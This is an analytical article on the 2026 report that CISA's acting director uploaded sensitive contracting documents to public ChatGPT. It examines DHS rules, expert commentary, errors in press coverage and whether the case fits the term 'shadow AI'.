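# Shadow AI warnings from security experts after the CISA ChatGPT uploads of January 2026

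## What happened at CISA, and what is shadow AI?

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools or accounts for work without the employer's approval or oversight. An example is an employee pasting a draft contract into a chatbot to summarise it, using an account the employer doesn't know about. The term comes from shadow IT, which is any device, program or online service that staff use for work without their IT department knowing, such as a private file-sharing account. Chatbots used this way are also shadow IT, but they are useful mainly because people give them text, so ordinary use sends data outside the organisation.

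Definitions of shadow AI vary. ITPro's *CISA's interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT* defines it as tools that security teams have not expressly authorised, so those teams cannot track what staff upload. By that definition, a tool can count as shadow AI even if no rule forbids it.

The ITPro article concerned the use of ChatGPT by Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that he had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. Two days later, Bloomberg Law published *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026), and security practitioners were soon citing the case in calls for tighter controls. The "shadow AI" label is open to dispute because Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT.

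Public ChatGPT here means the consumer service, free or paid, which people use under OpenAI's consumer terms. An enterprise account is one the employer buys and manages under a contract that limits what the provider may do with the data. The two can look almost identical on screen. A personal account is one the employee opened, even if they use it on a work computer.

"For official use only" (FOUO) is a marking that US agencies put on sensitive but unclassified information that is not meant for release. Classified information is marked confidential, secret or top secret. An FOUO document is therefore not officially "secret", though its exposure can still do damage.

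Data-loss prevention (DLP) software inspects data leaving an organisation and logs, warns about or blocks whatever breaks the organisation's rules. For example, it might look for the words "for official use only" in a file that someone is uploading to a website. An alert records a policy violation but does not show that any outsider saw the data.

### The agency and its acting director

CISA was founded in November 2018 and is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It protects the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps state governments and the private owners of critical infrastructure protect theirs. Much of its work is advisory, so other organisations look to it for guidance on risks of this sort. The agency was also shrinking at the time, having lost at least a third of its staff to buyouts and early retirements within a year, according to Axios' *CISA acting director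 shifted to new role at DHS* (2026).

Gottumukkala joined CISA as deputy director in May 2025. CISA said he had previously been commissioner and chief information officer of South Dakota's Bureau of Information and Technology. Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security who appointed him, had been governor of South Dakota. By the end of the month he was also acting director. The Senate had not confirmed Sean Plankey, President Trump's nominee for the permanent post, and Gottumukkala continued to run the agency into 2026.

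### What the officials told Politico

Politico's report relied on four unnamed DHS officials. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026), published the day after, gives a detailed account of what they said.

When Gottumukkala joined, DHS was blocking ChatGPT for most of its employees because it was concerned that outside systems could retain or reuse sensitive information. Staff had approved alternatives such as DHSChat, a chatbot the department had built and configured to keep users' inputs on federal networks. Three of the officials said that soon after he arrived, Gottumukkala personally asked for special permission to use ChatGPT. He made the request to CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer, according to Mediaite's *Trump's Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*. One official said that he "forced CISA's hand" to get the tool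 and then "abused it".

He then uploaded contracting documents marked FOUO. Automated network sensors detected the uploads in August 2025 and raised several warnings meant to stop the theft or accidental disclosure of government material. One official said there were several such warnings in the first week of August alone.

Senior DHS officials responded with an internal review of whether the uploads had harmed government security or broken departmental policy. Two of the four sources told Politico that the review reached the department level. According to TechRepublic's summary of their account, Gottumukkala met with senior DHS officials to go over what he had uploaded, and Joseph Mazzara, then the department's acting general counsel, and Antoine McCord, its chief information officer, helped assess the possible harm. Gottumukkala also met with CISA's chief information officer, Bob Costello,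 and its chief counsel, Spencer Fisher, to discuss the incident and the proper handling of FOUO material.

DHS policy calls for an investigation of this kind whenever sensitive but unclassified information is exposed. Investigators are supposed to establish the cause and effect of the exposure, then decide whether discipline is appropriate. Discipline can range from retraining or a formal warning to suspension or loss of a security clearance. The reviewers' conclusions in this case were not public when Politico published its story.

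All of this comes from unnamed people inside an agency with open quarrels. In December 2025, Politico reported that Gottumukkala had failed a counterintelligence polygraph that he needed to pass to see certain intelligence. DHS called the test "unsanctioned", and at least six career employees went on leave over it. When a House committee asked him about the episode on 21 January 2026, he said that he did not "accept the premise of that characterization". He had also tried to remove Costello, whose office had handled his ChatGPT request, but other political appointees blocked the move. Some officials may therefore have had reasons to talk and to describe the matter unkindly, so words like "abused" and "forced" should be treated with caution. There is less reason to doubt that he requested access to ChatGPT, received permission and used it, because CISA's own reply supports much of that sequence.

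### What CISA confirmed, and the disputed dates

Marci McCarthy, CISA's director of public affairs, sent the reply to Politico and to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, where Weslan Hansen reported it. She said Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT, "with DHS controls in place", and described his use as "short-term and limited". She added that he last used the tool in mid-July 2025, under "an authorized temporary exception granted to some employees", and that CISA still blocks ChatGPT unless it has approved an exception.

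CISA confirmed that its acting director had permission to use ChatGPT for work and that he used it. It also said that other employees had exceptions, correcting the impression in some coverage that he alone had access. In the passages that the outlets printed, McCarthy neither confirmed nor denied that the acting director uploaded FOUO documents, and she did not say which "DHS controls" were in place. If the officials are right about the uploads, the controls raised alerts but did not prevent the uploads.

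The two sides also disagree on timing. Hansen, in *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception*, pointed out that a last use in mid-July does not match warnings in the first week of August. Both dates could be right if the alerts lagged, for instance if a check of older traffic in August flagged uploads from July. Gottumukkala may also have kept using ChatGPT after the date CISA gives, or one side may have its dates wrong. The timing matters because the exception was temporary. Whatever one thinks of his choice of documents, he had permission to use ChatGPT in July but may not have had it in August. Nothing published so far settles when the uploads took place.

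### Errors in later accounts

The story spread quickly, mostly through sites that had no sources of their own, and several retellings depart from what Politico's officials said.

Politico cited anonymous officials as saying that none of the files were classified, and IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* correctly attributes the claim to them. ITPro wrote instead that the DHS review had found this. The error is small, but it presents a remark by anonymous sources as an official finding, and none of the review's findings are public.

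Da Costa's *U.S. Acting Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files to ChatGPT* wrongly described the documents as classified, which no other account does. Uploading classified material to a consumer website would have been far more serious, and different rules would have applied.

Breen writes in *Cybersecurity Chief's AI Slip Sparks Federal Security Review* that Gottumukkala uploaded the files "accidentally". The officials said he asked for the tool and then put documents into it, which does not sound like an accident, although he may not have thought about the markings. The word perhaps came from the description of the alerts, which are meant to catch unintentional disclosure as well as theft, but their purpose doesn't show what he intended.

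Breen also repeated the charge that the official who uploaded the files had bypassed his own agency's controls, and IBTimes UK used "bypassing" in its headline. But he got an exception from the office that grants them. Another official may have felt that he pressured that office, but that would not mean he bypassed the controls.

*CISA Leadership's ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, makes the reverse mistake and describes him as authorised to upload the FOUO contracting materials. CISA claimed only that he had permission to use ChatGPT. Whether that permission covered documents marked FOUO remains one of the main unknowns in the case, and it was among the first things Congress asked.

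### Senator Grassley's questions

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, reacted to Politico's report by calling Gottumukkala "in over his head, if not unfit to lead". The more specific inquiry came from the president's own party. On 5 February 2026 the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala a letter. Protecting sensitive information, Grassley (2026) wrote, "starts at the top", and he set a deadline of 19 February for answers to eight questions:

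1. Was each of the allegations in Politico's report accurate?
2. Why did Gottumukkala seek permission to use the public version of ChatGPT, and on what basis did he obtain it?
3. What did "short-term and limited" mean, and how far did his actual use go?
4. Did he receive any guidance on the scope of that use?
5. Which documents did he upload? (Grassley wanted a list and a copy of every one.)
6. What did the review find? (Here he asked for an unredacted copy.)
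7. Had anyone tried to contact OpenAI about removing the documents from its platform, and if not, why not?
8. Was Gottumukkala still using public ChatGPT for government business, or did he plan to?

The questions address gaps in CISA's statement. Answers to the third question would separate what he was allowed to do from what he did, and together with answers to the fourth would show whether anybody had told him to keep FOUO files out of ChatGPT. The fifth and seventh concern the damage. "Contracting documents" might mean little more than routine paperwork, or it might include prices, suppliers and technical details of the systems CISA buys, and outsiders cannot judge the exposure without knowing which. A request to OpenAI would at least have shown that the department tried to limit the exposure.

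### His departure from CISA, and the missing answers

On 27 February, eight days after Grassley's deadline, a senior DHS official confirmed to Axios that Gottumukkala was leaving CISA for a post at the department's headquarters, which ABC News had reported first. He became director of strategic implementation, and Nick Andersen, until then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, replaced him as acting director. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role* (2026) gives the same account, also from a DHS official who asked not to be named.

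Neither outlet reported that DHS gave the ChatGPT uploads as a reason for the move. The senior official said that Gottumukkala had done "a remarkable job in a thankless task" and described the move as part of Noem's efforts against "waste, fraud and abuse". Axios reported it in the context of growing doubts about his qualifications, and listed the uploads and the polygraph together. In the same week, Costello again received reassignment orders, after a failed attempt in January, and the agency's acting head of personnel was moving too. The uploads probably hurt Gottumukkala, but they were one embarrassment among several, and it would be a stretch to say that he lost his post over them. DHS has not said publicly that it disciplined him for them.

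On 11 June, Senator Grassley (2026) sent Andersen six questions about a different CISA leak. According to press reports in May, an employee of a CISA contractor had kept a public repository called "Private-CISA" on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It held passwords and cloud keys for internal CISA systems and for several accounts on Amazon's cloud service for government. Grassley referred to his February letter in one sentence, saying it concerned "allegations" that the previous acting director may have exposed sensitive information on public ChatGPT, and he did not mention having received a reply.

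As of December 2026, there appears to be no public reply to the February letter, though CISA may have answered it privately. There also appears to be no inspector general's report on the uploads and no published finding from the DHS review. The public record still lacks the list of documents and any word on whether someone asked OpenAI to delete them.

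## What did the security experts say?

The Politico report (Sakellariadis, 2026) prompted comment in the security trade press. None of the commentators claimed to have seen the documents or the DHS review. Their remarks are about the general risk and add no evidence about what happened at CISA.

ITPro spoke to Alastair Paterson, chief executive and co-founder of Harmonic Security, and Carl Wearn, head of threat intelligence analysis at the security company Mimecast. Breen, writing for the trade site KBI Media, quoted Irina Raicu, director of internet ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, and Chris Hutchins, who runs a data consultancy. ClearanceJobs' *ChatGPT and the Lessons Shaping Government AI Use* (2026) also quoted Jim Purtilo, an associate professor of computer science at the University of Maryland; Ensar Seker, chief information security officer at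 the threat intelligence firm SOCRadar; and Ross Coffman, a retired Army lieutenant general who is now president of the technology company Forward Edge-AI.

Some companies also wrote about the case on their own blogs. The most detailed post is *When the Watchman Stumbles*, an unsigned article from Zecurion, which sells DLP software.

Most of what these people said comes down to four claims:

1. Once data is in a public AI tool, the sender loses control of it.
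2. The practice is widespread.
3. Pressure to work faster drives it.
4. Leaders set the example.

Their advice covers technical controls such as DLP, approved tools, and policies, which here include training and governance.

| Speaker | Main claims | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Paterson | Any organisation is susceptible | "Urgent controls", of no stated kind |
| Wearn | Control is lost; pressure drives use; leadership matters | Clear guidelines, governance frameworks |
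| Raicu | Education has lagged behind adoption | More education, by implication |
| Hutchins | Governance and workflows failed; chatbots lower people's guard | Better governance, by implication |
| Purtilo | Text given to a public tool is not private; the safeguards caught the material | Reinforce training |
| Seker | Nobody can fully verify what happens to the data; the exception was the weak point | Consistent behaviour, especially from leaders |
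| Coffman | The data becomes "accessible to all"; combining documents raises their sensitivity | Training and education |
| Zecurion | Control is lost; staff are trying to be efficient | DLP that covers AI tools, limits on who may use which tool with what data, audit logs |

### Losing control of the data

Wearn told ITPro that when someone enters a contract, email or internal document into a public AI model, "control is lost in seconds". He said there is often no clear way to get the data back or to know where it might surface. Seker said that even when users mean no harm, nobody can fully verify whether a public AI service keeps their data, reuses it or exposes it later. Purtilo advised people to treat anything they enter into a public AI tool as non-private.

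These claims are about what the sender can know and do. Wearn and Seker would still be right that the employer had lost control of a file even if nobody read it before the provider deleted it.

Coffman went much further, saying that information placed in a commercial language model "becomes accessible to all". Taken literally, this is wrong, because uploading a file to ChatGPT does not let other users open it. CyberHoot's *Cybersecurity Leader Uploads Sensitive Files to AI* (2026) says more narrowly that the model may use the files to answer other people's questions. Zecurion similarly warns that the provider can train a model on the data and that the model might then reveal it. Such a leak would require the provider to train on the file and the model to reproduce something recognisable from it.

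Zecurion describes this route and then says, "This is exactly what happened at CISA," but Politico's sources described only the uploads. Nobody has reported that OpenAI trained a model on the documents or that any of their contents reached another user.

Coffman also raised the problem of combining documents, which doesn't depend on his broader claim. FOUO material is now labeled "controlled unclassified information", or CUI. He pointed out that several such documents together can need protection at the Secret level or higher, because the combination may reveal more than any one of them. One contract might name a supplier, another the software version, and a third the office that depends on the software. A chatbot makes it easy to combine these documents, and a public chatbot does this on a system that isn't cleared to hold the result.

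This is a reasonable concern about putting a series of government files into one tool. Whether it applies to CISA depends on which files Gottumukkala uploaded, and that list has not been published. Seker noted that contracting papers can reveal an agency's internal processes and the services its operations depend on, as well as prices and suppliers.

### Is the practice widespread?

Paterson called the CISA case "obviously embarrassing but not without precedent", and said it showed that any organisation is susceptible to shadow AI. ITPro supported this with a survey by the security company BlackFog, in which 49% of workers admitted using AI tools at work without approval. Bloomberg Law noted that company and government officials keep using public AI tools even as enterprise versions spread.

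Paterson cited the Pentagon as a precedent, recalling reports that staff there had used DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, "for days" before it was blocked. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Staff Used DeepSeek’s Chatbot for Days Before Block* (2025) confirms his account and, citing one unnamed defence official, puts the period at "at least two days". During that time, Defense Department employees connected their work computers to servers in China to use the chatbot.

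The Star's reprint of the article, *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), reports that defence officials raised concerns after noticing that staff were using the tool. Late on Tuesday 28 January 2025, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, moved to block the website. The block was incomplete at first, so on Wednesday some staff saw a "Website Blocked" notice while others could still reach the site.

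According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stored user data in China under Chinese law, so anything staff typed into the site left the Pentagon's control. The Pentagon's IT staff were still working out how many employees had used the site. Paterson used the episode to show that a new chatbot can reach a closely guarded workplace before the network team reacts. But the episode isn't evidence of a leak, because the article doesn't mention anyone uploading a document or entering sensitive information.

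It is also unclear how many of these employees broke a rule, because the rules differed by service. According to The Star, the Navy had banned DeepSeek on the Friday before the block and said it already had guidance against using open-source AI for official work. The Air Force had no specific guidance on DeepSeek, but it restricted putting sensitive information into commercial AI systems without approval. In a June 2024 memo, the Army had warned about data privacy but discouraged commands from banning generative AI outright.

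Thousands of Defense Department staff were meanwhile using DeepSeek with permission through Ask Sage, an authorised platform that does not connect them directly to Chinese servers. The number comes from Nicolas Chaillan, the platform's founder and chief executive, who had an interest in publicising its use. The Pentagon objected to both the model and the direct connection, and "staff used DeepSeek" can refer to either the approved or the unapproved route.

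Another detail from the article supports Paterson better than the one he cited. US military personnel began downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek's code to their workstations in the autumn of 2024, and security teams raised no concern because they had not seen the link to China. This went on for months rather than days. But a model that runs on a local machine does not have to send its inputs anywhere, so the downloads posed a different risk from using the website.

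Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the Pentagon's chief information officer the following month to ask about the effect on national security (Budd, 2025). He cited a 2023 report on the department's use of mobile apps and suggested that misuse of apps on staff devices might be more than "a series of isolated incidents". His letter shows that Congress took the matter seriously, but it doesn't independently confirm the DeepSeek episode, because he relied on Bloomberg for that account.

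Two cases, both in the US government, cannot show how common the practice is elsewhere. Breen and Zecurion both argue that if the head of the national cyber agency can do this, less careful organisations must be worse off. They may be, but Gottumukkala used ChatGPT through an exception that most DHS staff did not have, so his conduct is a poor guide to how often ordinary employees do the same. Breen asks what is happening inside organisations with weaker controls and reasonably answers "who knows".

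### Pressure, carelessness or ease of use

ITPro gives conflicting accounts of why Wearn thinks workers use shadow AI. It first paraphrases him as saying that they usually have "no malicious intent" and are "simply being careless". It then quotes him directly as saying that shadow AI is growing "because people are under pressure to move faster, not because they are careless". The direct quotation is the better guide to his view.

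Reminders and training might be enough if staff break the rule through carelessness. But staff who knowingly break it to meet a deadline learn nothing new from a reminder, and their employer would do better to change the deadline or give them a permitted tool that is as fast.

Hutchins offered another explanation, telling Breen that the informal, low-friction interface of generative AI tools weakens the psychological barriers that normally protect sensitive information. Even without a deadline, someone who would hesitate to email a contract to a stranger may paste it into a chat window without thinking of it as sending anything. A warning that appears as the person pastes the text might help by restoring that hesitation.

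Raicu blamed organisations that promote AI without explaining its risks. She said education about privacy and security has been "largely missing from the massive push toward AI adoption", and that organisations and individuals don't seem to learn from one another's documented failures. CISA showed some of that push in its own reply, reported by Hansen, in which it called itself "unwavering in its commitment to harnessing AI" and tied this commitment to an executive order from President Trump.

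Raicu also warned that AI enthusiasts need to be able to explain indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document and an AI system that reads it follows them as if they came from its user. This is a serious problem, but it is separate from the CISA case. There, a person sent files out with no attacker involved, and nobody has suggested that injected instructions played a part.

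None of the four explanations comes with evidence about Gottumukkala himself, whose reasons for wanting ChatGPT are still not public.

Seker doubted that ignorance was the problem. He told ClearanceJobs that the case was notable because "it wasn't a lack of tools or awareness, but an exception granted". That fits poorly with Raicu's diagnosis and Coffman's call for more training. Seker is probably closer to the truth about CISA, because DHS had its own chatbot and the acting director knew that he needed permission to use ChatGPT, though he may still have misunderstood what he could put into it. Raicu was talking about organisations in general, where far fewer people will have had any instruction.

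### Leaders and the example they set

Wearn said that "leadership, accountability, and clarity" now matter as much as the technology, and that managers should work with staff to set clear guidelines. Seker said that "consistent behavior, especially from leadership" defines a mature approach to security. Breen also reports that unnamed critics online argued that rules fail when leaders are given exceptions.

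One idea is that staff copy their superiors, so an executive who ignores a rule teaches everyone else to ignore it. No commentator gave evidence of this at CISA, where the uploads became public because officials objected to them. The other idea is that senior people can get exceptions that junior people cannot, and that staff may find it hard to refuse a senior colleague. This fits the known facts much better, since the chief information officer's office had to decide on a request from the head of its own agency.

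Hutchins similarly called the case "a problem of governance and workflows" and said it was not an AI problem at its root. He blamed gaps in how organisations govern AI tools and did not see the case as an argument against using them. He did not say which step in CISA's workflow failed, though the exception is the obvious candidate.

### Who recommended what

ITPro names neither DLP nor approved tools as a remedy. Paterson asked for "urgent controls" without specifying any. Given his company's business, he may have meant DLP, but the phrase could equally refer to a blocked website or a rule about who may have an account. Wearn's advice was entirely about guidelines and governance.

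Zecurion is the only one of these commentators that plainly recommends DLP. It says that older DLP systems focused on email, USB drives and employees' computers, and that they now need to inspect what people send to AI services. It wants the software to check both the document and its destination, rather than just block a list of websites, so that it could allow a contract to go to an approved internal tool but stop the same contract from going to a public one. The company also wants employers to decide which roles may use which AI tools with what kinds of data, and to log who sent what to which service.

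The experts give the least explicit support to providing approved tools, though this is a familiar remedy. ClearanceJobs mentions that DHS staff can use DHSChat, but none of its three speakers recommends giving staff such an alternative. Zecurion comes closest to recommending one, because its controls assume that an approved tool exists, and it cites the DHS systems that keep data on federal networks as an example of good configuration.

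The commentators disagree about training. Coffman called people "our first line of defense" and said that education could make them the strongest link. Purtilo saw the alerts as a chance to reinforce training. Zecurion argues that people will always make mistakes, work under pressure and misunderstand how generative AI works, so "being careful" is not a strategy and a memo is not enough. This is a fair objection to relying on training alone, but nobody in this group proposed that. Purtilo, for example, paired training with safeguards that had already flagged the material.

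He and ClearanceJobs drew a more positive lesson from the case than the others did. The article says that the alerts, audits and reviews "functioned as designed" by catching a problem early, but this is only partly true. An alert after an upload lets the employer identify the document and may prevent the next upload, but the first document has already left the employer's control. Breen warns that such problems rarely come to light at the moment of use and emerge later, in audits, customer inquiries or legal proceedings. If the officials' account is right, DHS found its problem sooner than that.

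DHS already had most of what the commentators recommend, including network monitoring and its own chatbot. The commentators don't say who should approve an exception for the head of an agency, how long it should last or which documents it should exclude. Zecurion's rule about matching people, tools and types of data comes closest to an answer.

### What the speakers sell

Several of the commentators work for companies that would gain if readers took their warnings seriously. Harmonic Security sells software that monitors what employees put into AI tools and can block sensitive data, so Paterson's call for urgent controls is close to a call for the kind of product his company sells. Mimecast is best known for email security and also sells data-protection software. Zecurion's post ends with a pitch for its data loss prevention (DLP) product, and CyberHoot sells security training.

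Other experts' remarks were less closely tied to their business interests. Hutchins, who sells advice on data strategy, saw a governance problem. Neither Seker of SOCRadar, which sells threat intelligence, nor Coffman of Forward Edge-AI, which develops security technology for government customers, recommended a product in his remarks. Raicu and Purtilo spoke as university staff.

KBI Media belongs to a group that Breen co-founded and that also owns a marketing agency for the cybersecurity industry. The publisher therefore earns money from the kind of company it covers, though this doesn't show that anyone paid to appear in Breen's article.

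These companies' claims can be true even though they have a commercial interest in them. The companies see a lot of customer data and may well notice a problem before academics do. Their interest is more likely to affect what they emphasize, because a company with a product to sell has little reason to tell a reporter that the danger is modest or that a cheap fix would be enough. Their claims deserve the most weight where someone without a product agrees. Purtilo supports the modest version of the claim about lost control, and Bloomberg's reporting supports Paterson's account of the Pentagon. *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a government body, has since warned that unapproved AI tools can expose corporate data. No commentator without something to sell backed the call for DLP in particular.

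The experts' advice does not always promote what they sell. Wearn could have recommended software but talked about leadership instead. Zecurion, however, slants its account of the case to favour its product. It says that an organisation without a log of AI use cannot assess the damage after an incident, and compares this to DHS officials "scrambling to review the acting director's uploads". But according to the officials, DHS held that review because its own monitoring had caught the uploads.

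## Was the CISA case really shadow AI?

Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT, and DHS's monitoring detected the uploads, so "shadow AI" is an awkward name for the case. How well the term fits depends on its definition and on whether he last used ChatGPT in July or August 2025.

### Three definitions

In its 2026 annual threat report, Netskope, which sells cloud security software, defines shadow AI more broadly than ITPro or BlackFog do.

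| Source | What counts as shadow AI | Does the CISA case fit? |
|---|---|---|
| ITPro | Tools that security teams have not expressly authorised, so they cannot track uploads | Not while the exception lasted |
| BlackFog, as ITPro reports it | AI tools that workers use without approval | Not while the exception lasted |
| Netskope | AI use "outside organizational visibility, policy, and control" | In part |

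The case meets neither part of ITPro's definition. CISA says it authorised the use, and the officials say its sensors recorded what he uploaded. It is unclear whether CISA's security staff had a say in the decision, because the request went to the chief information officer's office.

Under BlackFog's simpler test, the answer depends on the disputed dates. If Gottumukkala stopped in mid-July, as CISA says, he had approval throughout. If he was still uploading files in August and the exception had expired by then, the August uploads were shadow AI by BlackFog's definition and probably by ITPro's.

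Netskope's definition has three parts, and the company does not say whether use must fall outside all of them or only one. The uploads were visible to DHS, but they probably broke its policy on sensitive documents, and they put copies on a system DHS did not control.

Elsewhere in the same report, Netskope describes shadow AI as "employee use of unmanaged services and personal accounts", a definition that depends on the type of account. No outlet has reported who opened the account Gottumukkala used. If he opened it himself, Netskope could count him as a shadow AI user even though he had permission. Netskope's statistics on personal accounts can likewise include people whose employers had approved the use.

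### The DHS rules on commercial AI tools

DHS was changing its rules on commercial chatbots just as Gottumukkala arrived.

The earlier policy was a memo of 24 October 2023 from Eric Hysen, then the department's chief information officer. It encouraged staff to use commercial generative AI for work such as first drafts and research. They could use only conditionally approved tools, and only with "open-source information", meaning information that was already public. ChatGPT was one of the first approved tools, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases commercial generative AI guidance*. Staff also had to complete training and get their supervisor's approval, as MeriTalk reported at the time.

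A year later, *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce, 2024) repeated the limit. Boyce, who directed the department's AI Corps, wrote that employees could use ChatGPT and Claude "on publicly available information only". So even when DHS staff were allowed to use ChatGPT, they could not put FOUO documents into it.

The department's inspector general found too little oversight of this policy's conditional approval process, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. Then, in May 2025, DHS abruptly cut off employee access to all commercial AI tools. It did so because it suspected workers of improperly using them with sensitive data, according to two unnamed people in a Reuters story republished as InnovationAus' *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*. DHS did not answer Reuters' questions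 about it.

The Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, told its members about the new policy on 25 June. In *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*, Murray (2025) wrote that they must immediately stop using commercial tools like ChatGPT for work and cancel any subscriptions. They could instead use DHSChat, which could take FOUO material, or either of two other federal chatbots. The notice did not mention exceptions, though CISA's statement shows that CISA staff could get them.

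The old policy let trained DHS staff use ChatGPT, but not with FOUO documents. The new policy blocked nearly everyone from using it. An exception that allowed Gottumukkala to upload FOUO files would have given him more freedom than staff had under the old policy.

### The rule on FOUO documents

The handling of FOUO material has its own directive, which is much older than any chatbot. DHS issued the first version as *Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2004) and replaced it in January 2005. The main requirements of the 2004 text are:

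- Staff may share FOUO information only with people who need it for an authorised government function. The recipient does not need a security clearance.
- Any IT system that stores the information must have certification and accreditation under federal and DHS standards.
- Staff may not send it to personal email accounts or post it on a public website.
- They may post it on the DHS intranet or on other protected networks that the government controls or sponsors.
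- Anyone who learns of an unauthorised disclosure must report it by the next duty day.

The 2005 revision appears to have kept the limits on websites and email. The same limits are in the *Private Sector SBU fact sheet* (2009), a guide for infrastructure companies that follows the revised directive.

None of these rules mentions AI, so applying them takes some interpretation. Uploading a file to ChatGPT differs somewhat from posting it on a public website, because other users cannot open it. The requirements on storage and sharing apply more directly. An upload leaves a copy with OpenAI, which has no evident official need for CISA's contracting papers. There is also no public sign that DHS had accredited the consumer service to hold FOUO material, and the department's 2023 approval of ChatGPT covered only public information.

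The directive lets staff send FOUO documents by ordinary email when encryption is impractical, provided the recipient is entitled to them. It also lets any DHS employee or contractor mark a document FOUO if it falls into a listed category. The marking alone is therefore weak evidence of how much harm a disclosure would do. But some contracting papers are plainly sensitive. In its Sensitive Systems Policy Directive 4300A, DHS (2011) gave "pre-solicitation procurement documents, such as statements of work" as an example. A bidder who saw one early would have an advantage over the others.

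The 2004 directive also provides for an inquiry into the "cause and affect" of an incident. The same misspelling appears in the DHS policy quoted in Politico's *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version* (2026), so that policy probably kept this part of the text. In the 2004 version, the document's originator can request the inquiry. If CISA's contracting staff wrote the files, the people entitled to request one worked for Gottumukkala. Two of the officials said senior people at DHS led the actual review.

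The "controlled unclassified information" label is slowly replacing FOUO. The Coast Guard switched only in July 2026, when Barido (2026) told members in *Coast Guard adopts ‘CUI’ framework to better protect sensitive information* to protect the material exactly as before.

### The argument over the label

The argument for calling this shadow AI depends on what was uploaded. If approval to use a tool covers only certain kinds of data, then uploading an FOUO file to ChatGPT was an unapproved use of an approved tool. The history of the DHS block supports this reading. If Reuters' sources are right, the department blocked commercial chatbots because it suspected staff of giving them sensitive data, and its acting cyber chief then got an exception and uploaded sensitive data to one.

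CISA may not have given its permission freely. One anonymous official told Politico that Gottumukkala "forced CISA's hand". If so, the approval may have been little more than a formality. But this is only one person's account, and an approval given under pressure is still an approval. The office knew that he had the tool, whereas shadow AI usually means use that an organization doesn't know about.

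The case against calling this shadow AI starts from CISA's statement, reported by Hansen, that the user's access was authorised and had DHS controls in place. By CISA's account, he asked the right office for permission, got it and used the tool on a monitored network. One detail in the officials' story also supports this view. His August meetings with CISA officials covered the proper handling of FOUO material, which sounds more like a response to mishandled documents than to unauthorised software.

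Extending the label from tools to documents would also make it less useful. An employee who broke the rules by pasting a payroll file into the company's licensed chatbot would then be using shadow AI too. Employers need to deal with such uploads, but they won't find them by looking for tools they don't know about.

The case against calling it shadow AI seems stronger, at least for July. If the officials' account is right, the uploads are better described as mishandling of sensitive documents through an authorised tool.

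The Reuters story describes an episode at DHS that would fit the shadow AI label better. Two of its sources said that staff from DOGE, Elon Musk's government cost-cutting team, told DHS officials to use the Grok chatbot even though the department had not approved it. A DHS spokesperson denied that DOGE had pushed employees to use particular tools, and Reuters could not establish whether anyone followed the instruction. If anyone did, they used an unapproved tool without an exception, at the urging of powerful people.

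### How an exception process works

An exception process lets an organisation keep a rule while excusing someone from it for a stated reason. DHS described its process in the 2011 directive, and Customs and Border Protection's *Waivers and Exceptions Request Form* (2009) shows the paperwork. Both documents give a fair idea of what the department once expected, but they are old and deal mainly with computer systems that cannot meet a security rule. DHS may have handled requests for ChatGPT quite differently in 2025.

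The 2011 directive separates waivers, which last up to six months, from exceptions, which can be permanent. In those terms, CISA's "temporary exception" would have been a waiver. A request of this kind involves five things:

1. **A reason.** The form asks how the current policy affects the agency's mission. Since DHSChat could take FOUO documents, a good request from Gottumukkala would have explained what he needed that DHSChat could not do.
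2. **An approver.** In 2011, a request went through the agency's own chief information security officer and then to the department's, who made the decision. Whether anyone at department level approved Gottumukkala's request is unknown.
3. **A scope.** The form asks what the agency will do to reduce the risk and whether management accepts the risk that remains. For a chatbot, the obvious limit is a list of the kinds of data that the user may enter. CISA has not said whether it set one.
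4. **An end date.** A waiver request had to include a plan for returning to compliance. CISA called the exception temporary but has not published the date on which it ended.
5. **Monitoring.** The directive asks for a description of any "compensating controls", meaning safeguards that make up for the one being relaxed.

The alerts suggest that the monitoring worked. The approver and the scope look more doubtful.

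Gottumukkala was asking for approval from an office inside the agency he ran. Under the 2011 procedure, the last signature came from someone outside that agency, who would have found it easier to refuse. If the department's security chief did approve the request in 2025, the "forced CISA's hand" account is harder to accept, or at least incomplete.

The exception could have treated FOUO material in three ways. It may have barred it, in which case Gottumukkala broke the exception's terms. It may not have mentioned it, leaving him to work out that the FOUO directive still applied. Or it may have allowed it, in which case the approver set aside the department's usual limits and the sensors flagged something he had permission to do. The second seems most likely, if only because CISA stressed in its statement that the use was short and limited but mentioned no limit on documents. This is a guess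 that the written exception would confirm or refute.

The end date matters only if he was still using ChatGPT in August. In that case, either the exception lasted longer than CISA suggested or nobody restored the block when it ended. An employer can prevent the second problem by making access expire automatically.

### What this means for the advice

This case gives employers more reason to limit what data people may put into a tool, and to tighten the terms for anyone who gets an exception, than to search for unapproved tools. CISA already blocked ChatGPT by default, and its own staff had handled the request for an exception.

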